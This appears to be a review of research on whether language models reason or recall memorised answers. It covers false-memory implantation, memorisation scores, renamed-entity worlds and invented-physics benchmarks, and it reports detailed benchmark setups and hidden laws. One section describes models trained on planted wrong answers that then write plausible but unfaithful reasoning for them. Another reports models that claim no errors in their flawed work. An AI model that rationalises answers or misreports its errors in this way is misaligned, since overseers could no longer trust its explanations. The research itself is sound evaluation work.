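Jiang and Zhai also found the opposite case, in which a model learned something too narrow. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on correct answers to puzzles that used relation words other than "front" and "behind" until it scored 100% with those words. On puzzles that used "front" and "behind", it scored between 54% and 57%, about the same as before the training. A tester who used only the trained words would have thought the model's skill was perfect.

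All these results come from models that wrote out little or no reasoning. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off scored 77.1% on the first version, averaged over lines of up to 1,024 people. With reasoning set to high, it scored 99.9% on the first version and 99.4% on the second. With 2,048 people, the scores fell to 94.0% and 65.0%, but the researchers also presented these longest puzzles differently, so length may not be the cause.

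The point where a model starts to fail doesn't show why it fails. When allowed to reason, Qwen3.5-27B got 100% of the first-version puzzles it finished but only 87.0% of all of them, because it often ran out of room to write. The puzzles also have a shortcut. A person at the end of the line has only one neighbour and so appears in only one sentence. If Amy appears in only one sentence, and it puts her in front of somebody, she must be at the front of the whole line. The solver needs to find only that sentence among as many as 1,023. Jiang and Zhai accept that their test doesn't isolate reasoning over many steps.

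### Planting a false memory

Comparing answers gives only indirect evidence of how a model reached them. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning may not show how the answer arose, because a model might retrieve an answer from memory and then write an argument for it.

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) interfered with models' reasoning and memory separately to see which one the answer followed. They tested 11 open models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly.

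To interfere with the reasoning, they let a model write it out, added a misleading sentence (for instance, that a reliable expert suggests the answer is B), and had the model go on to a final answer. To interfere with memory, they trained the model on a wrong answer to the question. When they then asked for an answer straight away, the planted one came out 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the subject. Finally, they did both at once with two different wrong answers. They repeated all this with four models on 400 questions that had no answer options:

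| Model | Gives planted answer (memory changed only) | Follows misleading sentence (reasoning changed only) | Gives planted answer (both changed) | Follows misleading sentence (both changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 18.1% | 45.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 12.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 18.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

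Both kinds of interference changed some answers in every model, so Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and retrieval work at the same time and compete. The first two models in the table learned to reason by imitating the worked solutions of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other two were trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries solutions and gets a reward for right answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning were generally harder to mislead, as were larger models. The planted answers had less effect in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

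The misleading sentence is an imperfect test of reasoning. A model may follow it just out of deference to an expert, or ignore it because it has firmly memorized the right answer rather than because it reasoned well. The planted memories are also artificial, since the researchers trained each one into the models over eight passes, while a model may have met a real benchmark question only once. All 11 models were far smaller than leading models.

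It is more troubling that, after the memory training, the models could write plausible reasoning for a planted answer. One question was about which right of employees is now protected by a network of health, safety and environmental regulations. R1-Llama-8B originally chose healthy and safe working conditions. After the researchers planted "work-life balance" as the answer, it went through all four options and reasoned that safe conditions were a traditional concern, that the question seemed to be about something more modern, and that work-life balance fitted best. A reader would take this for an honest attempt that went wrong. Wang and colleagues found such after-the-fact explanations significantly more often in the models trained by imitation.

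They also looked inside R1-Llama-8B for the parts that determine whether an answer comes from memory or reasoning. They picked the 5% of its attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose activity best predicted which of the two the answer would come from. On mathematics and logic questions where the model had given the planted answer, they replaced these heads' activity with activity recorded from the original model. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Such evidence is better than anything the model writes about itself, but testers need access to the model's inner workings to collect it.

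### Tracing memory one token at a time

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the team behind WMDP) looked for memorization in unaltered reasoning. They needed a model with public training data, so they chose the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Li and colleagues take the 20 most probable tokens and count how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. If the model's favourites are also the most frequent continuations, they take this as a sign of memorisation. Their score for it is

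$$\text{STIM}_{\text{loc}} = \rho\big(\{P(x_i \mid p)\},\ \{f([w; x_i])\}\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 20$$

where $P(x_i \mid p)$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given everything so far, $f([w; x_i])$ is the number of times $x_i$ follows the words $w$ in the training data, and $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists have the same order. Two similar scores measure links with words in the question and with words earlier in the answer. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list, writing that one kind was "appearing 5" times. The first score was 0.81 for the wrong "5", because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

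The team gave the model four kinds of task, each in a common and a rare form. Accuracy on GSM8K problems was 82.0% in the common form and 25.6% in the rare one, which used larger numbers, decimals or binary. These changes also make the problems harder, so the drop can't be attributed to memory alone. The memorisation scores are more informative. They were higher for correct steps than for wrong ones in the common form, but lower in the rare form. Familiar patterns seem to help the model on common problems but lead it into errors on rare ones.

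Li and colleagues overstate their result when they report that memory of the immediately preceding words caused up to 67% of wrong tokens. The 67% is the share of wrong tokens for which the score for this kind of memory was the highest of the three, and one of the three will nearly always be highest, even if memory had nothing to do with the mistake. A better test is whether the scores can find the mistakes. In the GSM8K problems, the token with the highest score in a faulty step was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 16% for a token picked at random. Over all four tasks, the figures were 31% and 14%. The scores clearly find mistakes better than chance, but a frequent phrase can also be the right one, so a high score doesn't prove that the model had stopped reasoning.

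### When written reasoning counts as evidence

Nwadike and colleagues argue that tests of reasoning should examine a model's written steps as well as its final answer. They propose judging the steps by validity (whether they are sound) and faithfulness (whether they reflect how the model reached the answer). A careful reader can check validity, but faithfulness is much harder to judge from the text, as the argument for work-life balance shows.

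Theory gives some reason to trust written reasoning more on long problems. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, however hard the question is. Nwadike and colleagues cite proofs that this amount is not enough for some problems whose number of steps grows with the input. A model that writes down intermediate results can build on them for as long as the problem requires. If it correctly answers a problem that is too long to solve in one go, the written steps probably helped it reach the answer. This is consistent with Jiang and Zhai's results on the line puzzles, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 77.1% to 99.9% when they let it reason at length.

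Written reasoning may be unnecessary, or even harmful, on short questions. In one task from Li and colleagues, OLMo 2 had to capitalize well-known book titles. It got 87.5% right when it answered directly but only 26.7% when it reasoned step by step. It could already recall the titles, and writing out the steps gave it more chances to make a mistake. Many biology benchmark questions also test facts that a model may be able to recall without written reasoning. On those questions, a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model worked out the answer.

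## Parallel worlds with the names changed

Rewriting a question may stop a model from repeating a stored answer, but a new question about a famous city still lets it use everything else it knows about that city. *SynthWorlds* (2025), a framework for testing language models, instead changes the names across a whole body of linked facts. It has two matching collections of articles, one about real people and places and one about invented ones. Each task appears in both collections and takes the same steps to answer. A model's parametric knowledge (the facts stored in its weights) should help only with the real one.

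### Building the two worlds

The team started from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Albert Einstein, student, Nathan Rosen). They took subjects from Wikipedia's popular pages, added things linked to those subjects, and repeated this for 11 rounds. A few relations, such as "located in", dominate Wikidata, so the team gave rarer ones a larger share. They then kept a dense core in which everything had at least 19 links.

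Next, they had a language model invent a new name for every named thing. The new name had to suit the type of thing, so the Nile River could become the Lora River but not the Lora Pavilion. It also could not hint at the original, which ruled out "Torioka" for Tokyo because it sounds Japanese. Related names changed together. If Vancouver became Metronis, then George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. The team moved all dates forward by 39 years, which preserved their order and spacing. They left out populations and physical measurements because these can reveal the original, as a height of 8,848 metres would for Everest.

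GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote an article about each subject from the renamed facts. It wrote the invented version first because a model writing about Austria might add details about Vienna from its training data, which has nothing on a country that doesn't exist. It then put the real names back to produce the second version. Robert Silverberg, a science fiction writer born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, appears in the invented collection as Yardley Raleth Quor, a science fiction writer born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974.

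To check the disguise, the team told GPT-5-mini that each invented article described something real, asked it to guess what, and deleted every article it identified. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the text of 28 articles and found no contradictions, and a third inspected 30 pairs of questions and found nothing wrong. Some slips probably remain, because one sample question from the real collection asks when somebody began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that nobody changed back. The whole project cost about $372 in model fees.

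### Two tasks and a measure of the gap

The first task has 1,200 questions in each world, and each question requires two to four facts from different articles. One question asks when the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for a particular science fiction award. The solver has to find that Harlan Ellison wrote it, then that he was nominated in 1971. A question from the invented world asks when Merith Watts founded the institution where Jorith Luque studied.

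In the second task, navigation, the model starts on one page and has to reach another by following links, with a limit of 30 moves. Each world has 1,000 pairs of pages, and the shortest route is typically five clicks.

The team tested GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2. All are well behind the best models of late 2026. For the questions, the models worked under four conditions:

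- with no documents
- with the results of one search
- with repeated searches between steps of reasoning
- with ten articles supplied, including all the ones they needed

The team scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. If the correct answer is "Grand Palace" and a model writes only "Palace", all of its words are right but it has given only half of the answer, so it scores 67.

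The team calls the difference between the worlds the knowledge advantage gap:

$$KA = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

Here $P$ is a model's average score in each world under the same condition. With no documents, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 in the real world and 0.2 in the invented one, so its gap was 21.4 points. The table gives its scores under each condition, followed by the gaps for three other models.

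| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash gap | gpt-oss-20b gap | gpt-oss-120b gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| Articles supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −9.2 |

The near-zero score in the invented world confirms that models can't answer those questions from memory. Models also do poorly on the real-world questions when they rely on memory alone.

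### Why the gap persists with search

A single search raised GPT-5-mini's scores in both worlds but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points. The team concludes that one search helps disproportionately in the real world and reinforces the model's reliance on what it already knows. Repeated searches narrowed the gap to 16.2 points. In the abstract, the team calls this a "persistent knowledge advantage gap" and sees it as a sign that AI systems need better ways of working in unfamiliar settings.

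GPT-5-mini's advantage in the real world over the invented one grew in points but shrank greatly in proportion. With no documents, its real-world score was about 100 times its invented-world score. After one search it was about twice as high, and after repeated searches about 1.4 times as high. The ratio was almost certain to fall because the invented-world score started near zero.

The last row of the table matters more. When the models were given the right articles, the gap disappeared or reversed. GPT-5-mini's reversal is small enough to be chance, but gpt-oss-20b did 10 points better with invented names. The team attributes this to remembered facts distracting models from the text. Whatever the reason, these models could combine facts about unfamiliar people at least as well as facts about famous people.

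So for the questions, most of the problem lies in finding the articles, as the team says. The top five results of the single search included 56.1% of the needed articles in the real world and 45.0% in the invented one. The search program also relies on language models, and turns text into lists of numbers to find passages with similar meanings. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that programs of this type do badly with rare names, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) treats the weakness as inherent in the method. Invented names are the extreme case of rare names, so part of the gap comes from the search tool, and a different tool might give a different gap for the same model.

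An 11-point difference in finding articles can still produce a 25-point difference in scores in two ways. A question may need four articles, so missing one can make the answer wrong. Or the model may fill in the missing fact from memory, which works only for questions about the real world. Both probably happen, and the average scores don't show how much each contributes.

Navigation gives better evidence that the models used their memories. GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of real-world attempts and 19.8% of invented ones when it saw only the links on each page. When it could also read the pages, the figures were 52.3% and 30.6%. Reading helped much more in the invented world but left a gap of 21.7 points. The other five models had gaps of 9 to 18 points.

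The researchers also counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned something that had not appeared on any page they had visited. On the way to Brussels, for example, one model noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although it had not yet come across Belgium. When the models saw only links, GPT-5-mini mentioned such outside information in 48% of its steps in the real world, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. When they also saw the page text, the rates fell to 35% and 15%.

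A model that does better with the real names may still be reasoning. If it knows about Belgium, it has a rough idea of where unopened pages lead, and using that knowledge well takes some reasoning too. The shortest route is the same length in both worlds, but choosing the next link is a different problem for a model that already knows something about the page behind it. As its name suggests, the gap measures how much stored knowledge helps on a task, but it doesn't divide a score into a part due to memory and a part due to reasoning.

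Comparing the two gpt-oss models supports this reading. With links only, the larger model reached 39.9% of its targets in the real world and 16.2% in the invented one, while the smaller model reached 28.6% and 13.2%. The larger model did better in both worlds, but its gap was 8 points wider, presumably because it knew more. A wide gap is therefore not a sign of poor reasoning, and a model that fails everywhere will have a gap of zero.

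### A second test with the documents supplied

A later study, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), conflicts with the encouraging result in the last row of the table. It used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each, and ten fictitious versions of every article that changed numbers and dates as well as names. Hand-written rules kept the results sensible, so that the dead and injured, for instance, still added up to the total casualties. The models always had the article to read when answering.

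On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the article, all nine models did worse in the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% across all the questions. When the researchers varied how long gpt-oss-20b reasoned, it still did 3.1 to 4.4 points worse in the fictitious versions.

If the models had simply recited what they remembered, their wrong answers about the fictitious articles should often have matched the real-world facts. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps in some less direct way. The result rules out blind recitation as the main cause of the errors, but memory could still help on the real articles, where a model that is unsure of its reading could settle on the answer it remembers. Without that help on the fictitious articles,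 it may make an ordinary mistake, which needn't match the real fact.

Flaws in the test could also explain some of the drop. Changing numbers can make a question ambiguous or its stored answer wrong, and these flaws would lower scores only on the fictitious questions. One audit found problems in about 1.4% of the questions, and the team fixed them. Even a small share of faulty questions could matter when the gap is only 3.4 points.

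### Whether invented names are harder

A gap would also appear if invented names were just harder for models to handle. There is some reason to worry about this, because models did badly on the earlier puzzles about people in a line when the words for directions were made up.

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues took a planning puzzle about stacking blocks and replaced its terms with unrelated ones, so that "pick up" became "attack", while keeping the logic the same. The open model QwQ-32B solved 96% of the puzzles in their usual wording, but only 5% to 47% with substitute words, depending on which of 15 sets was used. It did worst when the substitutes suggested a coherent activity of their own, such as planting and harvesting. When the substitutes were random strings of characters, the model unexpectedly recognised the original puzzle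 and translated the strings back.

Those substitutions changed the words for actions. *SynthWorlds* keeps those words, so a writer is still born somewhere and still wins awards. Invented names for people and places should hurt performance less, and two results suggest that they do. First, models given the right articles did no worse in the invented world. Second, Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models on reasoning questions that had the same answer in the real and fictitious versions, and only three did significantly worse on the fictitious ones, even though everything around the answer had changed. Still, unfamiliar names could make reading slightly harder while the absence of distracting memories makes it easier, and the two effects could cancel out.

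Names can also carry information that doesn't depend on memory. Silverberg won the Hugo Award for Best Novella and the Locus Award for Best Novella, and both names state what the award is for. In the invented world the awards are called The Storyteller's Legacy and The Storyteller's Connection, which don't mention novellas. A model that sees only links loses this description as well as its knowledge of the awards, so the links-only navigation gap probably overstates the value of stored facts.

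### What the new names leave in place

Renaming removes facts about particular things, such as where Silverberg was born or which country Ghent is in. It leaves unchanged the English language, ordinary objects such as dogs and oxygen, the meaning of relations such as "doctoral advisor", and general expectations about the world, such as that cities belong to countries and parents are older than their children. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly disguises language puzzles by altering the spelling while preserving the logic of the solution.

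Some particular facts may survive the renaming too. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which describes models trained on text with most names removed, points out that a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name. In *SynthWorlds*, the article on Mumbai becomes one on a city called Crescendo, which belonged to a state called Lumeria until 14 August 1986. Subtracting 39 years gives 14 August 1947, the eve of Indian independence. GPT-5-mini evidently missed this, but a stronger model might not. Any model that recognised the original facts could use its memory in both worlds, which would make the gap too small.

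None of the tasks in *SynthWorlds* is hazardous, so the results apply to dangerous capabilities only by analogy. They would be a poor reason to discount a high score on a test about known weapons, where stored knowledge is a large part of the concern. They are more relevant to whether a model can reason without the relevant facts in memory. But only the names in the invented world are new, and the relations are all of kinds already familiar to the model. To test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule, researchers have to change the world's laws as well as its names.

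## Invented worlds with unknown laws

The articles in *SynthWorlds* contained every fact a model needed. In 2026, several research teams built simulated worlds where the model has to work out a law itself by running experiments, then use it to predict something new. A memorised answer is useless if the law holds only inside the simulation, although knowing some physics may still help the model guess what kind of law to look for.

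### One session from prompt to score

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds in which particles move under a hidden force. They published 11 and kept the rest private. In some worlds, the force weakens unusually quickly or slowly with distance. Others have invisible particles, an extra dimension of space or a steady drift in one direction.

A session opens with a prompt that casts the model as an expert physicist in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours. The prompt includes instructions for requesting experiments and using a tool that fits constants to data, but no information about the force.

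In one of the public worlds, a fixed particle at the centre acts on a movable probe. The hidden law is

$$a = -\frac{5}{2\pi}\,\frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\frac{\cos(\pi t/2)}{r}$$

where $a$ is the probe's acceleration away from the centre, $r$ is its distance from the centre, $t$ is the time, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are properties of the two particles that the model can set. The force attracts the probe for one unit of time, repels it for two, attracts it for one more, and then repeats.

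The model has up to 16 rounds. In each round it can choose where the probe starts, how fast it moves and when to measure it, and the simulator returns the results with random noise added. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a broad sweep and noticed that the probe's velocity went up and down. It then measured over much longer times and concluded that the force must change with time. It checked this with the fitting tool and submitted its answer in round four.

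In another attempt at the same world, Opus 4.7 guessed from the early part of the motion that the force was constant. It then measured over even shorter times, when the force weakens too little to reveal the mistake (only about 1% in the first tenth of a time unit). A request to the fitting tool returned an error, and the model submitted the wrong law in round five with most of its budget unused.

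The final answer has two parts, a short explanation and a program that predicts the particles' motion. The testers fit up to five constants in the program to the data the model has already collected, then run it on particles the model has never seen. The error is

$$\frac{\text{average of } \lVert \hat{\mathbf r}-\mathbf r\rVert^2}{\text{variance of the true positions}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is a predicted position and $\mathbf r$ the true one. A program that always predicted the average position would score about 1, and a pass requires less than 0.1.

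Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a human-written rubric, and a pass requires at least 9 out of 10. This second test catches programs that predict well for the wrong reasons. In a world where the force weakens unusually slowly with distance, Qwen3.5 submitted the ordinary inverse-square law. Its predictions were almost perfect, but its explanation scored 5.

### Results by model

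Wiemann and colleagues gave 11 models five attempts at each world. The last column counts a world as passed if any of the five attempts passed.

| Model | Average explanation score (out of 1) | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
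| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The other four models never passed. Only Opus 4.7 passed about half of the worlds, and only with five attempts, though Wiemann and colleagues write that the strongest models do so.

The models did worst where something was hidden. In the public world with ten invisible particles, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 ever suggested that invisible particles existed. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could cause, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

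These laws are less alien than they sound. Physicists have written about short-range forces, extra dimensions and expanding space for decades, and one of the public worlds uses the ordinary inverse-square law. The training data can't tell a model which law holds in which world, but it can supply a list of candidates to try. A human physicist would probably start from a similar list. GPT-5.5's failures suggest that the list matters, because in 9 of the 20 public-world attempts where its predictions missed the mark, the main problem was that it hadn't considered the right kind of law. (Opus 4.7 did this sorting, so the count is approximate.)

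### Who chooses the experiments

A model could get a good score by analysing data well even if its experiments were poor. To separate the two skills, Wiemann and colleagues also ran sessions with random starting conditions. The model still saw the results, proposed laws and fitted constants, so any difference in score should come from the choice of experiments.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose their own experiments. The open models did about equally well either way, which suggests that the experiments they chose were not very informative. Wiemann and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in a chart.

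Wiemann and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from 2 to 16. Opus 4.7 improved steadily with more rounds. GPT-5.5 started well ahead, but after four rounds its explanations and pass rate stayed about the same and only its prediction error kept falling. They think GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then adjusted the constants.

### Real relations and altered ones

Knowing real physics could help or mislead a model in an invented world. Zhao, He and colleagues (October 2026) tried to measure both effects in *SCIGAME*. They collected 20 classical scientific relations and 24 new ones from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, then made an altered version of each by changing its constants or exponents or by adding terms. The two versions have the same input and output variables, so a model needs data to tell them apart.

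The models worked under three conditions: with no data, with four observations that the testers had chosen, or with experiments of their own. In the last case a model could go on experimenting until it was confident enough to answer. Zhao and colleagues measured each prediction's error relative to a tolerance:

$$e = \frac{|\hat g(x) - g(x)|}{a + \lambda\,|g(x)|}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the true result for input $x$, $\hat g(x)$ is the model's prediction, and $a$ and $\lambda$ set the tolerance. For example, if $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a prediction can miss a true value of 100 by up to 2. An attempt succeeds if $e$ is at most 1 for every hidden input. A stricter score also requires the exact formula.

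The table gives the ordinary success rates of two OpenAI models when they had no candidate formulas to choose from.

| Relation | GPT-6 Astra, no data | Astra, four observations | Astra, own experiments | GPT-5.6 Terra, no data | Terra, four observations | Terra, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 56.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Classical, altered | 0.0% | 20.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
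| New | 23.6% | 90.3% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 63.9% | 26.4% |
| New, altered | 0.0% | 41.7% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 30.6% | 5.6% |

Without data, all nine models in the study scored zero on the altered relations, so memory alone could not solve them. But Astra predicted almost a quarter of the new relations within tolerance without data, although it never gave the exact formula. It may have worked out its predictions from older physics and the task description. Using only papers published after a model's training cutoff keeps those papers out of its training data, but that data can still contain information that makes their results predictable.

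Zhao and colleagues put most weight on the strict score, which is far lower. With its own experiments, Astra found the exact formula for 1.7% of the altered classical relations and 16.7% of the altered new ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that knowing the familiar laws hinders models on altered versions. That may be right, but they altered the two collections in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Astra also found the exact formula for only 19.4% of the new relations in their original form. It often fitted a formula that predicted well but had the wrong structure. Such a formula may be good enough for predictions within the tested range, but understanding the system or predicting far outside that range would require the right structure.

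Familiar laws affect what models assume before they have any data. In an easier version of the test, a model sees both the classical formula and an altered one and has to say which holds. Without data, Astra was right about 98.3% of the unaltered classical relations and none of the altered ones. When it ran its own experiments, it was right about all of them.

Astra's high scores with its own experiments depend partly on how many it ran. On the altered new relations, Astra succeeded in 65.3% of attempts when it had eight observations chosen by the testers, but in only 30.6% when it had to succeed within eight experiments of its own. Successful attempts often took between 9 and 64 experiments. The table therefore can't show whether Astra chose its experiments well, which the random sessions in *DiscoverPhysics* were designed to test. Terra usually did worse when it chose its own experiments.

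Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 relations come mostly from physics, that each condition has only three repetitions, and that five of the nine models are versions of GPT. They also note that the simulations have no measurement noise, which makes experiments much more informative than they would be in a laboratory.

### Forcing real physics onto another world

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) describes invented worlds in everyday language instead of giving the model numbers to fit. In one of them, force equals mass times velocity ($F = mv$) instead of mass times acceleration ($F = ma$), so a steady push gives an object a steady speed at once, and the object stops the moment the push ends.

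The model reads 12 observations of this world and has to explain them with a few rules. It must avoid words such as "velocity", "mass" and "friction", so that it can't simply borrow textbook physics. In later sessions it makes its rules more precise, uses them to predict new situations and checks its work. Each session starts with only the text of its earlier answers.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts, and 6 of the 15 passed. Gemini failed four times at the first step because it reverted to $F = ma$, even though the observations contradicted it. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time but failed three attempts because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Graded on physics alone, 9 of the 15 attempts would have passed.

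Six of 15 also passed in a second world, which follows Aristotle's physics: heavier things fall faster, and a cart stops soon after it is no longer pushed. This theory appears many times in models' training data, nearly always as an example of a mistake. Some of the marking was severe. Opus 4.7 failed one attempt because it predicted how a feather would fall in a chamber with no air instead of saying that such a chamber was impossible, which seems hard to learn from watching carts and stones.

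The third world is the hardest, and no attempt at it passed. Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the speed of a spinning top. The models made 60 numerical predictions, all in the right direction, but 23 were the wrong size. The usual mistake was to assume that energy shrank by 1% per second and to calculate everything else from that. In this world, a spring that swings 10 cm to each side should swing 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds. If its energy shrank by 1% per second instead, it would still swing about 6 cm, because the energy is proportional to the square of that distance.

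This is good evidence that a model can describe the new rule correctly and then still use familiar physics in its calculation. The zero is less informative, because one wrong prediction was enough to fail an attempt. Many attempts also failed earlier, often because the model didn't conclude that everything shrinks at the same rate. Ten observations can't prove a universal rate, so some of that caution was reasonable.

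The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In 67% to 83% of the attempts that contained an error in the physics, depending on the world, the model ended by reporting that there was none.

### When nobody says that a law has changed

Unlike all of these tests, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did not tell models that there was something to discover. The researchers put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, told them to explore freely and gave them up to 100 turns. The models could push, throw and carry the objects, or design tools such as a pendulum. In all but one of the 15 scenes, which followed ordinary physics, the researchers had changed one law so that, for example, red balls attracted each other or heavier objects fell more slowly.

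An attempt counted as a discovery only if the model's final report stated the law correctly and its experiments supported everything the report claimed. GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 7 of 42 attempts (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did.

In one scene, a hidden force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten units of time. When the red ball started moving again by itself, Astra dropped its planned test, measured the delay and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed the same restart but continued with its plan.

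Astra's lead over the other models is partly due to how well it supported its claims. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of attempts, close to Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence, and neither did any from six other models. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, and the evaluation ran without human intervention. The judge may have been right about all of these reports, but the zero pass rates would be more convincing if people had checked a few of them.

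When Yang and colleagues told Astra that laws might have changed and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Much of the difficulty therefore remained even when Astra had been told what to look for. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. Taking away the option to build tools reduced the rate to 4.8%.

The scene with ordinary physics checked for false alarms. Across all the models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it, either for claiming that a law had changed or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. One model reported that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor, when the ball had been moving at a different speed before each push. The judge rejected none of Astra's reports on this scene.

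### Invented organisms and chemistries

A similar test for biology exists mostly as a plan. *Alien Biology* (Oblinger, 2025) proposes software that generates living systems with their own molecules, organs, organisms and diseases. A model would experiment on one of these systems and then carry out a task in it, such as predicting who will fall ill, speeding up growth or curing a disease.

The program stores each world as a set of nested parts. One example world contains 300,000 particles of food and 15,000 single-celled organisms, each with 65 structures that supply it with energy. Processes convert some molecules into others or move them between parts. The model has no access to the code for these processes and can only take measurements and actions, such as heating a part for a certain time. The testers decide how much to tell it about the world, from a bare list of names to detailed descriptions.

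To make these worlds lifelike, Oblinger would train the generator on thousands of processes from real biology. The generator would learn, for instance, that metabolism often runs in cycles, but would keep none of the real molecules. Testers could then make a world larger, or add more levels between molecules and organisms, to find the point at which a model starts to fail.

Some of this exists. The project's website lists a working simulator of chemical reactions in organisms with several compartments, along with tools for creating diseases, replacing names and comparing a model with simple baselines (Oblinger, 2025). *Alien Biology* also has public code and demonstrations. Oblinger predicts that current models can't keep building new concepts on ones they have just worked out, but the white paper and the project page give no scores for any AI model, so the prediction is still untested.

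Oblinger argues that the generator is too small to store the details of real biology, so a model can't succeed by remembering them. This seems right for particular molecules and pathways. But a model trained on text about feedback loops can still recall that it should look for them, as Oblinger accepts. The test assumes that models have already learned the general methods of biology and measures how well they can apply those methods in an unfamiliar system.

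### Do the results carry over to real work?

Invented worlds rule out memorised answers, but they also remove much of the knowledge that makes a model useful. A model helping someone plan real harm could use all of that knowledge, so it might fail a test set in an invented biology and still give dangerous advice about real biology. A low score in an invented world is therefore less reassuring than a failure on the easy tests Righetti described, where the model could use everything it knew.

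High scores might not carry over to actual research either. Real experiments are slow, expensive and noisy, and somebody has to carry them out, whereas Astra could run hundreds of perfect experiments for only the price of the computing. Such tests therefore have low ecological validity, and training could widen the gap between scores and real ability. Wiemann and colleagues note that models passed many more worlds in five attempts than in one, which suggests that reinforcement learning could raise their scores. They caution that higher scores wouldn't show that the models had improved at science in general.

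Oblinger replies to these objections that a scientist needs to learn both from texts, which ordinary benchmarks already test, and from interacting with a system, which is all *Alien Biology* is meant to test. The worlds are highly simplified, but a model still has to isolate parts, form hypotheses and try interventions, as a biologist would. If the two kinds of learning are independent, a model's score in an invented biology should also be some evidence of how it would learn in chemistry or sociology. Oblinger presents this independence as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

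Other researchers have moved closer to real science. *SCIGAME* uses newly published relations, though Zhao and colleagues had to simplify them. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* also argues for using real data. It describes simulated laboratories as a step towards measuring scientific ability, but says that they "don't quite test" whether a model can find creative solutions to messy, open-ended problems. Some testers use unpublished biological data for the same reason. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows the answers to open questions, so testers have no answers against which to mark a model.

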